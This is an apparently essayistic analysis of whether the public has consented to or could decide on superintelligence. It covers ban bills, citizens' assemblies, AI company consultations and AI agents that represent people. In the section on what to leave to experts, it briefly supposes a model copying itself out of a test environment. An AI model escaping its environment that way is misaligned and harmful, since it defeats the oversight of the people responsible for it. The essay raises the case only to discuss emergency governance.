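The size of this effect depends on the share of voters needed to change the law. Let *t* be that share, at least one half, and let *p* be the share who want superintelligence to be legal. An existing ban ends only if *p* reaches *t*, and a new ban passes only if the opposing share, 1 − *p*, reaches *t*. When *p* lies between 1 − *t* and *t*, the policy already in force therefore stays. With a 60% threshold, that range runs from 40% to 60%. With a two-thirds threshold it runs from about 33% to 67%, and with unanimity it covers every division of opinion, as in the ten villagers' argument over their machine.

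Nearly every country now allows companies to build superintelligence by default. The signatories want to reverse that default and then make it hard to change back. This would give them an advantage if an ordinary majority could impose the ban but only a supermajority could lift it. For example, a legislature might pass the ban when 55% of people favour it. If support later fell to 45%, most people would want the ban lifted, but a rule requiring 60% to lift it would keep it in place.

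This asymmetry is partly justified, because a ban is easier to undo than a superintelligence. But that justifies only some extra protection for the ban, and people who think superintelligence would cure their illness have reason to resist a threshold that nobody could ever meet. One reader of thezvi's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the statement's conditions. Lawmakers who want to protect both sides could use a sunset clause, which makes a ban expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so supporters of the ban would have to keep winning votes.

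### The House of Lords debate and the British bill

Britain's House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January 2026. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, wanted development to go ahead only if it was safe, controllable and under international agreement. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Clement-Jones endorsed a prohibition until there was scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", though he didn't say how to measure that buy-in. Most of the disagreement was about feasibility. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Lord Markham worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first than about the West's own projects. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended the government's policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators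 and did not promise a new law.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The published text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, counts a system as superintelligent if it can seriously harm national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

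Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system, or intentionally deploys or operates one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft also restricts "precursors". The Home Secretary would have to monitor major suppliers of computing power and set precautions against improving AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies. Letting AI systems do AI research with substantial autonomy would be a crime with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence.

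The draft doesn't make lifting the ban depend on public agreement. It doesn't mention a referendum or an assembly, has no expiry date and sets out no procedure for lifting the ban, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary majority. The Home Secretary could also widen it by naming further precursors. Both Houses would have to approve some of these additions, but new kinds of monitored resource would be added unless Parliament objected.

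Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill, but the government opposes it, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers are considering narrower measures on national security. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. It was unlikely to get much further without government backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

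### The American bills

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence much more broadly than the statement does. A system would count if it matched or exceeded human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The statement concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so signing it doesn't mean endorsing a ban on AI that only matches people at many tasks.

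According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

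The sponsors' summary contains no public-agreement condition either. The pause would end when officials were ready, whatever the public thought, and the ban would stay in force unless Congress changed the law. Yet when he announced the bill, Sanders said that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. He may think it is enough for elected legislators to act for voters, but people in other countries don't elect Congress.

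As of November, both bills were in committee. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the ban at the top of the new Congress's agenda. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. President Trump could then veto them, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which makes it harder to change the current default of no ban. If a ban became law, a president who supported it could use the same power to veto its repeal.

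### Did anyone consent to the ban?

Critics object that the ban would itself be an imposition, because it would take effect before anyone had asked the public. Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* that a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider, since AI-powered research might save his life. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, asks who would enforce a worldwide ban when the Senate has authority only over the United States. It also objects that ControlAI, a London-based group, advised on the American bill. Advocacy groups help draft many laws, so ControlAI's role hardly discredits the bill, but the enforcement question is serious. Ball makes a similar point about the statement, arguing that preventing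 superintelligence everywhere would require a dangerous concentration of global power.

The signatories reply that the companies are the ones imposing something. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it was acceptable, and that when the institute asked, people said no. He is right that the companies didn't ask. But the institute polled only Americans, and a poll by supporters of a ban doesn't amount to public consent to the ban.

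Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. People accept that a drug company must show its product is safe before selling it, and nobody holds a referendum first. Russell's reply explains the scientific condition well, but not the requirement for public buy-in. Under the statement, a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if the public disliked it.

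Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, denies that a worldwide ban needs a global regulator. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes that a coalition of strong countries ban superintelligence at home and use its control over advanced chips to stop everyone else. But the countries outside the coalition would live under a rule they had no part in making.

A legislature could answer much of the objection at home by passing a ban that expires after two years and holding a referendum on whether to renew it. The ban would then lapse unless voters chose to renew it. Its supporters would have to accept that companies could build superintelligence if they lost the vote, which would be very hard for those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

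## How would a citizens' assembly on advanced AI work?

A citizens' assembly that helped to decide on a superintelligence ban would have several steps, from choosing the question to getting a response from officials. Whoever controls any step can influence the result.

Snohomish County in Washington State, which has more than 870,000 people according to Barrett and Greene, went through the whole procedure in 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents spent three weekends deciding how the county government should use AI, if at all. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number as 40, which is how many the organisers had planned for. An assembly on superintelligence would have a much larger subject, but it would face several of the same difficulties.

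### From the question to the official response

Whoever writes an assembly's question limits the answers its members can give. The 2021 Global Assembly, an online assembly of 100 people from around the world, considered how humanity could address the climate crisis "in a fair and effective way", wording chosen by a committee, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, a successor assembly in 2026 discussed "what changes, if any" people should make to how they grow and eat food. The words "if any" left members free to recommend no change. The question "How should we govern superintelligence?" assumes that somebody will build it, while "Should anyone build superintelligence, and on what conditions?" lets members answer that nobody should.

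Some Snohomish members thought the county had already settled the main question. After seeing a list of the AI tools the county was using, including licence-plate cameras and software that helps 911 operators decide what to ask, one member asked why the group had been convened. Another, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers answered that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers agreed to attach them to the final report. An assembly on superintelligence would need a similar way for members who reject the question to put their views on record.

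The organisers sent letters to thousands of residents, paid those who took part $500 and provided childcare. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* estimates the work at about 40 hours, so the pay came to roughly $12.50 an hour. One facilitator, who used to collect comments on planning for a nearby city, said retired homeowners tend to dominate ordinary consultations because young working families have no time to take part.

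The witnesses included law professors, heads of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected because they were writing rules for county staff. An assembly on superintelligence would need insiders, because few people outside the companies have worked on the most capable models. It would also have to hear critics who think those insiders are endangering everyone. Members can't rerun the experiments themselves, so much depends on who picks the witnesses. Opposing groups could each nominate some, and members could call others.

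Facilitators keep the discussion moving and stop confident people from taking it over. In Snohomish they also had members act out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an obtuse AI operator. Both scenes KNKX describes dramatise a complaint about AI. For balance, a facilitator could add a scene in which AI helps a patient get care faster.

Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% to pass. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or job classes, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short. The high threshold partly makes up for the small size of the group. If residents were evenly split on a proposal, fewer than one in 3,000 random groups of 29 would give it the necessary 24 votes. But an 80% rule also favours mild proposals. On a question like whether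 to ban superintelligence, neither side might reach 80%, and the default would again remain in place.

Officials then have to respond to the assembly's recommendations. They can promise beforehand to adopt them, put them to a referendum, or merely consider them, and that promise determines whether members share in the decision or only give advice. Snohomish councillors promised to consider the recommendations. France's climate assembly produced 149 proposals, several of which are now law, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). Requiring officials to respond by a deadline and give a written reason for each rejection would make it harder for them to ignore the recommendations.

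### Ten thousand letters and 150 seats

Suppose a country sends letters to 10,000 randomly chosen adults and 4% accept, which gives 400 volunteers for 150 seats. Barrett and Greene report that some assemblies abroad reach 15%, but most people still decline. Suppose also that 40% of adults have a degree, and that 5.5% of graduates accept, compared with 3% of everyone else.

| Group | Letters | Volunteers | Share of volunteers | Seats |
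|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4,000 | 220 | 55% | 60 |
| No degree | 6,000 | 180 | 45% | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 100% | 150 |

Graduates make up more than half of the volunteers, so the organisers set a quota. They draw 60 of the 220 graduates and 90 of the 180 others, which matches the country's 40–60 split. Real organisers balance several traits at once in the same way, such as age, sex and region.

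A quota can't correct for a trait that nobody measured. Suppose half of all adults are very worried about AI, and 5% of them accept the invitation, compared with 3% of the rest. Then 250 of the 400 volunteers are worried. If worry is unrelated to education, the quota won't change that proportion, and about 94 of the 150 members will be worried, compared with 75 in an assembly that matched the country. If all of them vote for a ban and nobody else does, the ban gets 63% of the vote, even though the country is evenly divided. Without self-selection, chance alone would produce a majority that large in roughly one draw in a thousand.

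Sending 100,000 letters wouldn't remove the bias, because the same sorts of people would accept. Enthusiasts could also be overrepresented, if they are more willing to give up their weekends. Members in Snohomish included Rhodes, who joined because she was "very against AI", and a software engineer who used it every day. Organisers can ask volunteers what they think of AI and set quotas for that too, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 for concern about climate change. They would need a reliable poll to set the quotas, which still wouldn't correct for other things that make people accept, such as trust in government.

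### A hundred seats for the whole world

In a global assembly of 100 members with seats in proportion to population, each seat would represent about 80 million people. Asia, with almost 60% of the world's population, would get 59 seats, and Africa, with around 18%, would get 18, based on 2023 figures from Our World in Data. Europe would get about nine, North and Central America with the Caribbean eight, South America five and Oceania one. India and China would have 17 or 18 members each. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, would have four. Britain and Kenya each have fewer than 80 million people, so either might get no seat.

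The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly came close to these proportions. Global Assembly (2021) announced that 60% of members would come from Asia and 17% from Africa, and that 70% would earn $10 a day or less. No address list covers the whole world, so the organisers used NASA population data to pick 100 points on the globe by lottery. They asked a community organisation near each point to recruit candidates, and a second lottery picked one of them as the member. *The Core Assembly* (2021), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, describes this as a mixture of lottery and co-optation. That description is fair, because anyone whom no local organisation approached had no chance of a seat.

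The organisers of the 2026 assembly also gave slightly more weight to regions vulnerable to climate change, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. Organisers of an assembly on superintelligence would have to decide whether anyone deserves extra seats, and there is no obvious candidate because everyone would be exposed to the risks. Ensuring that members can speak honestly is harder. Each member has a local host who helps with translation and practical matters, but a host can't make it safe for someone living under an authoritarian government to criticise a national AI project on a video call.

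### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would prefer a worldwide process of in-person assemblies but doubts there is time for one. In her August 2026 plan, a global deliberation has three tiers that run at different speeds, so that people would have some results if time ran out.

The quickest tier is the consultation through AI companies' chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people would say what, if anything, they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Models would summarise the answers by region so that disagreements stayed visible. Landemore expects Western users to put more weight on privacy and caution, and people in Africa and India to put more on development and national control of data. No assembly could match this for breadth or speed, but participants wouldn't deliberate with each other, because each would talk only to a chatbot.

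Landemore admits that the models would be biased as secretaries. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, in which some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. Several models could debate the draft, leaving a record of the positions they dropped, but a few companies would control all the models. Chatbot users are also unrepresentative of humanity, since people living on $10 a day are among the least likely to be online.

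In the middle tier, people would talk to each other live online, with AI only facilitating. They would test the chatbot draft, rewrite parts of it and check whether its reasons persuade people. The British think tank Demos has tried something similar on a small scale in the London borough of Camden, on adult social care. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents answered an opening question, and 41 of them, chosen by lottery, discussed the topic in three online sessions. The organisers then took the group's ideas back to the wider public. Part of the discussion was audio only, and several participants said they would have preferred to see each other.

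The slowest tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. They would feed into a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. These assemblies add time to study evidence, as well as official standing and public money, which companies can't supply. Landemore wants the UN to convene the global assembly so that the companies that started the process don't own it. No court could enforce the final text. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate, though doing so does some damage to their reputations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September essay with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) also presents a global assembly as a witness that rival powers could trust.

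The order makes sense if the alternative is no consultation at all. But if AI develops as fast as Landemore fears, only the chatbot draft would be ready in time. That draft would have the weakest claim to speak for humanity, and the companies would have the most control over it and could present it as the world's consent.

### Assemblies that have dealt with AI

The Snohomish assembly passed 35 recommendations. Members want county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight board of independent experts, community members and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan audits. Several dozen other proposals won more than half the votes but less than 80%, and the report lists them as having "broad support".

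It is too early to judge the assembly's effect. The county council recognised its work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but recognising recommendations isn't the same as adopting them. Even full adoption would change only how one county uses AI, since Snohomish has no power over what Anthropic or OpenAI trains.

Taiwan's government convened a larger group in 2024 to discuss fraudulent online advertisements that used deepfakes. Tang, then the digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people who were representative of the population. They met online at 44 tables of about ten. An AI system transcribed and summarised the discussions, prompted quiet people to speak and cut off interruptions after five seconds. An idea went forward only if everyone at the table could live with it, a standard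 Tang calls "consent, if not consensus". Only the people at the table had to consent, and the standard was designed to filter out the most drastic proposals. That July Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The assembly probably helped, but fraud was already a political priority, so it's hard to say how much.

Other public bodies are making similar efforts. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. In Brussels, about 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on making digital technology fair and sustainable, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026).

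The groups in Taiwan and Snohomish offer decent evidence that ordinary people can write sensible rules for AI that they meet in daily life. Neither group had to weigh a disputed chance of human extinction against medical cures. The Snohomish members could draw on knowing what it is like to call 911, but neither lay people nor experts have any experience of living with a superintelligence.

### The Citizens' Track and the Global Citizens' Assembly

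No global assembly on AI has met yet. The Global Citizens' Assembly, which the Iswe Foundation convenes, lists AI governance among the issues it plans to cover, but its 2026 assembly dealt with food and climate. In that assembly, 105 people from more than 60 countries met online twice a week for seven weeks, for a total of 42 hours. They agreed on 22 "Calls to Action", each with at least 85% support. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the deliberations.

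Rich Wilson, who works for Iswe and wrote the Democracy Without Borders article, says nobody engineered the shift. He may be right, but the organisers framed the topic and supplied the learning materials. Finding out whether the evidence itself moved people would require a second group with different witnesses. The assembly does show that strangers on several continents can finish a complicated job together across languages and time zones, which matters to anyone planning a global assembly on AI.

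The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect such assemblies to international negotiations. Its white paper came out on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The central idea is a "docking point", a place in an official process where negotiators must hear and consider the results of public deliberations. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies argues that without public participation, AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. He asks leaders to create the docking points and funders to pay for community assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to negotiators.

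By September 2026 the campaign was still mostly preparing. Citizens' Track on AI lists more than two dozen supporting organisations, an interim secretariat and workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its priorities in May included raising money. AI companies could pay for some of this work, but Tech Policy Press warns of the risk of co-option. The organisers have a model for a larger effort in an earlier Citizens' Track for climate, launched by Brazil's presidency of the COP30 summit, which aimed to reach 100,000 participants in 30 countries in its first cycle.

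Another problem is that the docking points could guarantee citizens a hearing at a meeting that decides nothing. The next UN dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and the Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* points to "a glaring lack of clarity" about what these dialogues are for.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving decisions to an assembly requires everyone else to defer blindly to it. Citizens outside the room didn't choose the members, can't vote them out, and haven't heard the evidence. Supporters reply that the assembly mirrors the public, so its verdict is what the public would have decided with better information. Lafont answers that deliberation changes members' minds, so by the end they no longer mirror the public. An outsider who disagrees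 with the verdict can't know whether she too would have changed her mind.

The 29-point shift in the food assembly illustrates her worry. A livestock farmer who wasn't on those calls has learned only that 105 strangers now think his industry should shrink. Wilson may still be right to treat the shift as a success.

One reply is that people defer all the time. Few voters read the bills their legislators pass, and a defendant doesn't choose the jury. Lafont can answer that voters know roughly what a party stands for and can punish it at the next election, while jurors apply a law that others made. Defenders of sortition also say that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to rule. But with 150 seats and 50 million adults, that chance is about one in 333,000 for each assembly, so the lottery is fair but gives almost nobody any control.

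Landemore's complaint about who decides now is a good reason to prefer an assembly to the status quo, but it doesn't show that the assembly has the right to bind people who reject its decision.

A referendum answers Lafont's objection better. Irish assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and liberalising abortion law, and voters then approved the changes by 62% in 2015 and 66% in 2018. Voters could follow the assemblies' advice if they trusted it and ignore it otherwise. Lafont accepts assemblies that advise the public, start debates or challenge government actions. Her objection is therefore strongest against the "assembly with a mandate" if its 150 members could lift a ban on superintelligence by themselves. It is much weaker if they write the question and explain the arguments to millions of voters, though whether voters pay attention to such advice is an empirical question.

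### What to leave to experts

Some critics accept assemblies only for certain tasks. An assembly that meets on three weekends could not handle the response if, for example, a company's new model copied itself out of a test environment. Engineers with access to the system would have to find out how it got out, which may involve security flaws that nobody should publicise, and someone would have to decide within hours whether to cut off a data centre.

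Before an emergency, members of a citizens' assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of faster medical research, and what officials may do if an emergency occurs. For example, they might let a regulator shut down a model for 30 days without a court order, provided it publishes its reasons. Afterwards, members could review whether the regulator and the company kept to those limits. Rose divides the work in much the same way, with the public setting values and priorities and experts working out the technical details. The Snohomish members also divided the work this way when they left audits to a board that includes technical experts.

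Values and technical details are hard to separate in practice, as with the capability level in a licensing rule. Snohomish members debated whether the county should drop an AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, and some preferred a limit of 5%. A sensible limit depends partly on how often human staff make mistakes, and the experts who measure that make value judgments when they choose what counts as an error. A sensible procedure would have the experts explain the downsides of each limit, and let members question the method and choose the limit.

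Rose would also leave matters "beyond public view", such as national security, to experts. That exception could cover most decisions about superintelligence, because a government that sees the technology as a weapon could classify nearly everything an assembly needs to know, including the incidents it is supposed to review. Citizens could still have a role, since ordinary people on American grand juries already hear evidence behind closed doors. A small panel drawn by lottery and sworn to secrecy could inspect classified incident reports and publish a verdict without the details. Everyone else would then have to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence, which is the deference that Lafont objects to.

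## What have consultations run by AI companies changed?

Consultations run by AI companies have led to some changes in the rules for chatbots and have tested methods that governments could borrow. Companies can reach far more people than any assembly can. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 people about AI in one week of December 2025, while the assembly in Snohomish County had 29 members. Companies can also act on the answers without waiting for a legislature. But none of the main exercises gave participants a say in whether a company builds a more capable system, or any way to make the company follow their advice.

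### How 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a model

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. A grader model compares pairs of answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, the "constitution". Training then pushes the main model towards the preferred kind of answer. Anthropic's employees put together the original list. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write one.

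For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population on age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in pilot runs had submitted confused statements. Screening made the exercise workable, but it excluded many people whom AI will affect anyway. The researchers cite a survey from that spring in which only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT.

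Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything technically infeasible, which left 275 statements. Participants voted on an average of 34 statements, so most saw only a small part of the list. They voted on each other's ideas without debating them.

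The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement's score was the share of group A that agreed multiplied by the share of group B that agreed:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid A) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B)$$

Suppose group A has two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of group A but only 30% of group B agree with a statement. About 73% of all participants agree with it, yet it scores 0.285. A statement that 88% of each group agrees with scores 0.77. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723, so the first statement would have failed and the second would have passed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right, since a large group that disagreed could block a statement. Smaller minorities had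 no such protection. If 5% of each group objected to a principle on religious grounds and everyone else agreed with it, it would score 0.90 and pass.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers kept the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public, mainly to avoid disrupting a training process that they knew worked with a document of that length. The cutoff had little to do with how much agreement ought to be enough. The scoring also removed ideas people disagreed about, such as a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot can manage without an official position on that question. Leaving out the disputed issue is harder with superintelligence, because people disagree about whether to build it, and dropping that question leaves the default in place.

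The researchers then reworded the remaining statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that...". About half of the concepts matched Anthropic's list. The public put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. Because each principle had to be an instruction for choosing between two replies, a demand such as "Anthropic should not build a more powerful model" could not have become one.

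### Did the public's model behave differently?

In its *Collective Constitutional AI* experiment, Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other the company's standard one. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic's blog post on the experiment calls that difference "clear but small".

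Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report that the standard model led by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of head-to-head comparisons. The lead was barely statistically significant. Anthropic's earlier post had reported no significant difference.

Some answers did change noticeably. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public's model declined to answer more often, and its answers were two or three percentage points less representative of Americans in every part of the political spectrum, even though a cross-section of the public had written its constitution.

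Nobody measured directly whether the model obeyed its new principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had still not investigated how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it later called "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have been unrelated to those prompts. The bias scores are decent evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules, but much weaker evidence that the company can make a model follow them.

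The two models were for research, and Claude still relied on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated. Neither the participants nor the Collective Intelligence Project could require Anthropic to adopt the public's principles. Anthropic again wrote the January 2026 constitution largely in-house. Landemore objects that the company didn't consult the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude, and she wants it to open the next revision to them.

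### OpenAI, Meta and the 81,000 interviews

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, funded experiments in consulting the public. The company chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes, but the teams had no power to make OpenAI consult people. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

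OpenAI later consulted people about its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company then surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the document. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. Of these exercises, this one has the clearest effect on rules a company actually uses.

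OpenAI still wrote the document, ran the comparison and decided what to change. The high level of agreement is also hard to interpret, because people can approve of a chatbot's rules without agreeing that the company should write them. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that mechanisms like this one help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a strong claim for a survey whose results the company can decline to act on.

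Meta went further in getting people to talk to each other. Its first Community Forum, run with help from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. Two smaller forums on generative AI followed. Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, and she wants Meta to make them a permanent institution. Organisers of such forums often survey participants before and after to see whether they change their minds. But these surveys only measure the effect on participants, and Meta could have ignored even a unanimous change of mind.

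Anthropic's interviews in December 2025 had the widest reach. The company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. A version of Claude asked a fixed set of questions and improvised follow-ups. Other Claude-based tools sorted the answers. The largest group, 19%, mostly wanted to do better work. About 27% worried that AI is unreliable, 12% that it is too restricted and 7% that it might escape control or cause extinction.

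Those percentages don't show what the public thinks about superintelligence. Everyone interviewed already used Claude. The interviewer first asked what they would like AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later asked what might go wrong. It didn't ask them to choose between policies. The method is better at finding things a multiple-choice survey would miss. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, which is useful for chatbot designers to know. Anthropic tells participants that it will use their answers to do research, improve its models and services, and publish findings.

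Anthropic also paid for a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, including people who never use AI. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Taken at face value, this means respondents want somebody else to make those decisions, which another survey can't achieve. The company called its existing policy proposals, such as mandatory safety tests, "relevant to these findings", but that doesn't mean the findings shaped them.

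### How much authority did the companies hand over?

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Democracy Levels framework, which grades the public's role in AI decisions from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Most of the company exercises fall near the minimal consultation end.

| Exercise | What participants settled | What the company kept | Place on the range |
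|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | The principles for one test model, within the organisers' rules | Whether to use them in a product | Some control, but only over an experiment |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Nothing; the teams built prototypes | Whether to use any of them | A test of methods, with no authority |
| Meta's forums, 2022–2024 | Their own opinions, after discussion | Every decision about its products | Consultation with deliberation |
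| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | Nothing directly | Which disagreements to act on | Consultation with a visible result |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nothing | The questions, the analysis and any response | Minimal consultation |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment changed the most of any of these consultations, because the votes determined most of the test model's constitution. But Anthropic wasn't going to sell that model, so it risked little by following the votes.

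Bachmann and colleagues also list the points in a system's development where the public could have a say, from whether anyone should build the system at all to the training data, the design and the goals of training. The exercises in the table came near the end, when the company had already decided to build a chatbot and wanted to know how it should behave. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should also help decide who takes part at each stage and how much weight each group gets, which the companies decided themselves.

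### Letting AI agents speak for people

If companies can't seat millions of people in a discussion, AI agents could take part on those people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested a system in which an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a debate with other agents. Another AI system drafts the resulting policy.

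The researchers began with invented people, whose life stories a language model had written. The group agreed at the earliest possible round in all 1,000 debates about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Real people rarely agree so easily, and the statements may have been vague enough to suit everyone, so the researchers switched the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another.

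They then ran 5,947 budget debates to see what gave an agent influence. Invented people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also did better. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 did better than those running on four rival models, and those running on Mistral Large did worst. If a real consultation worked this way, someone who could afford a better model or knew how to write a pushy prompt would have more influence over the result.

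Next, 746 Americans tried three arrangements. They could speak for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, have an agent speak for them, or give their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. On a 10-point scale, they rated speaking for themselves 7.6, having an agent 6.9 and the single system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

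The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. Agents closed only a little over half of the gap on the 10-point scale, and about 40% on ratings people gave during the discussion. "Speaking in person" also meant arguing with four bots, and some participants found it hard to keep up. Nobody in the study had tried a discussion among humans, and opinion split evenly when the researchers asked how agents would compare with one.

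These results measure how people felt about being represented. Most thought their agent had stated their views accurately, though one said the agent had been "steamrolled". The earlier debates used invented people, whom the researchers didn't intend as accurate forecasts of real ones, so those debates are evidence about how agents behave, not about what any public wants. The difference matters for consent because a real person who sits through an interview and sends an agent has at least authorised it to speak for her, while an invented person can't authorise anything. A company that consulted thousands of invented people would have only a computerised version of hypothetical consent.

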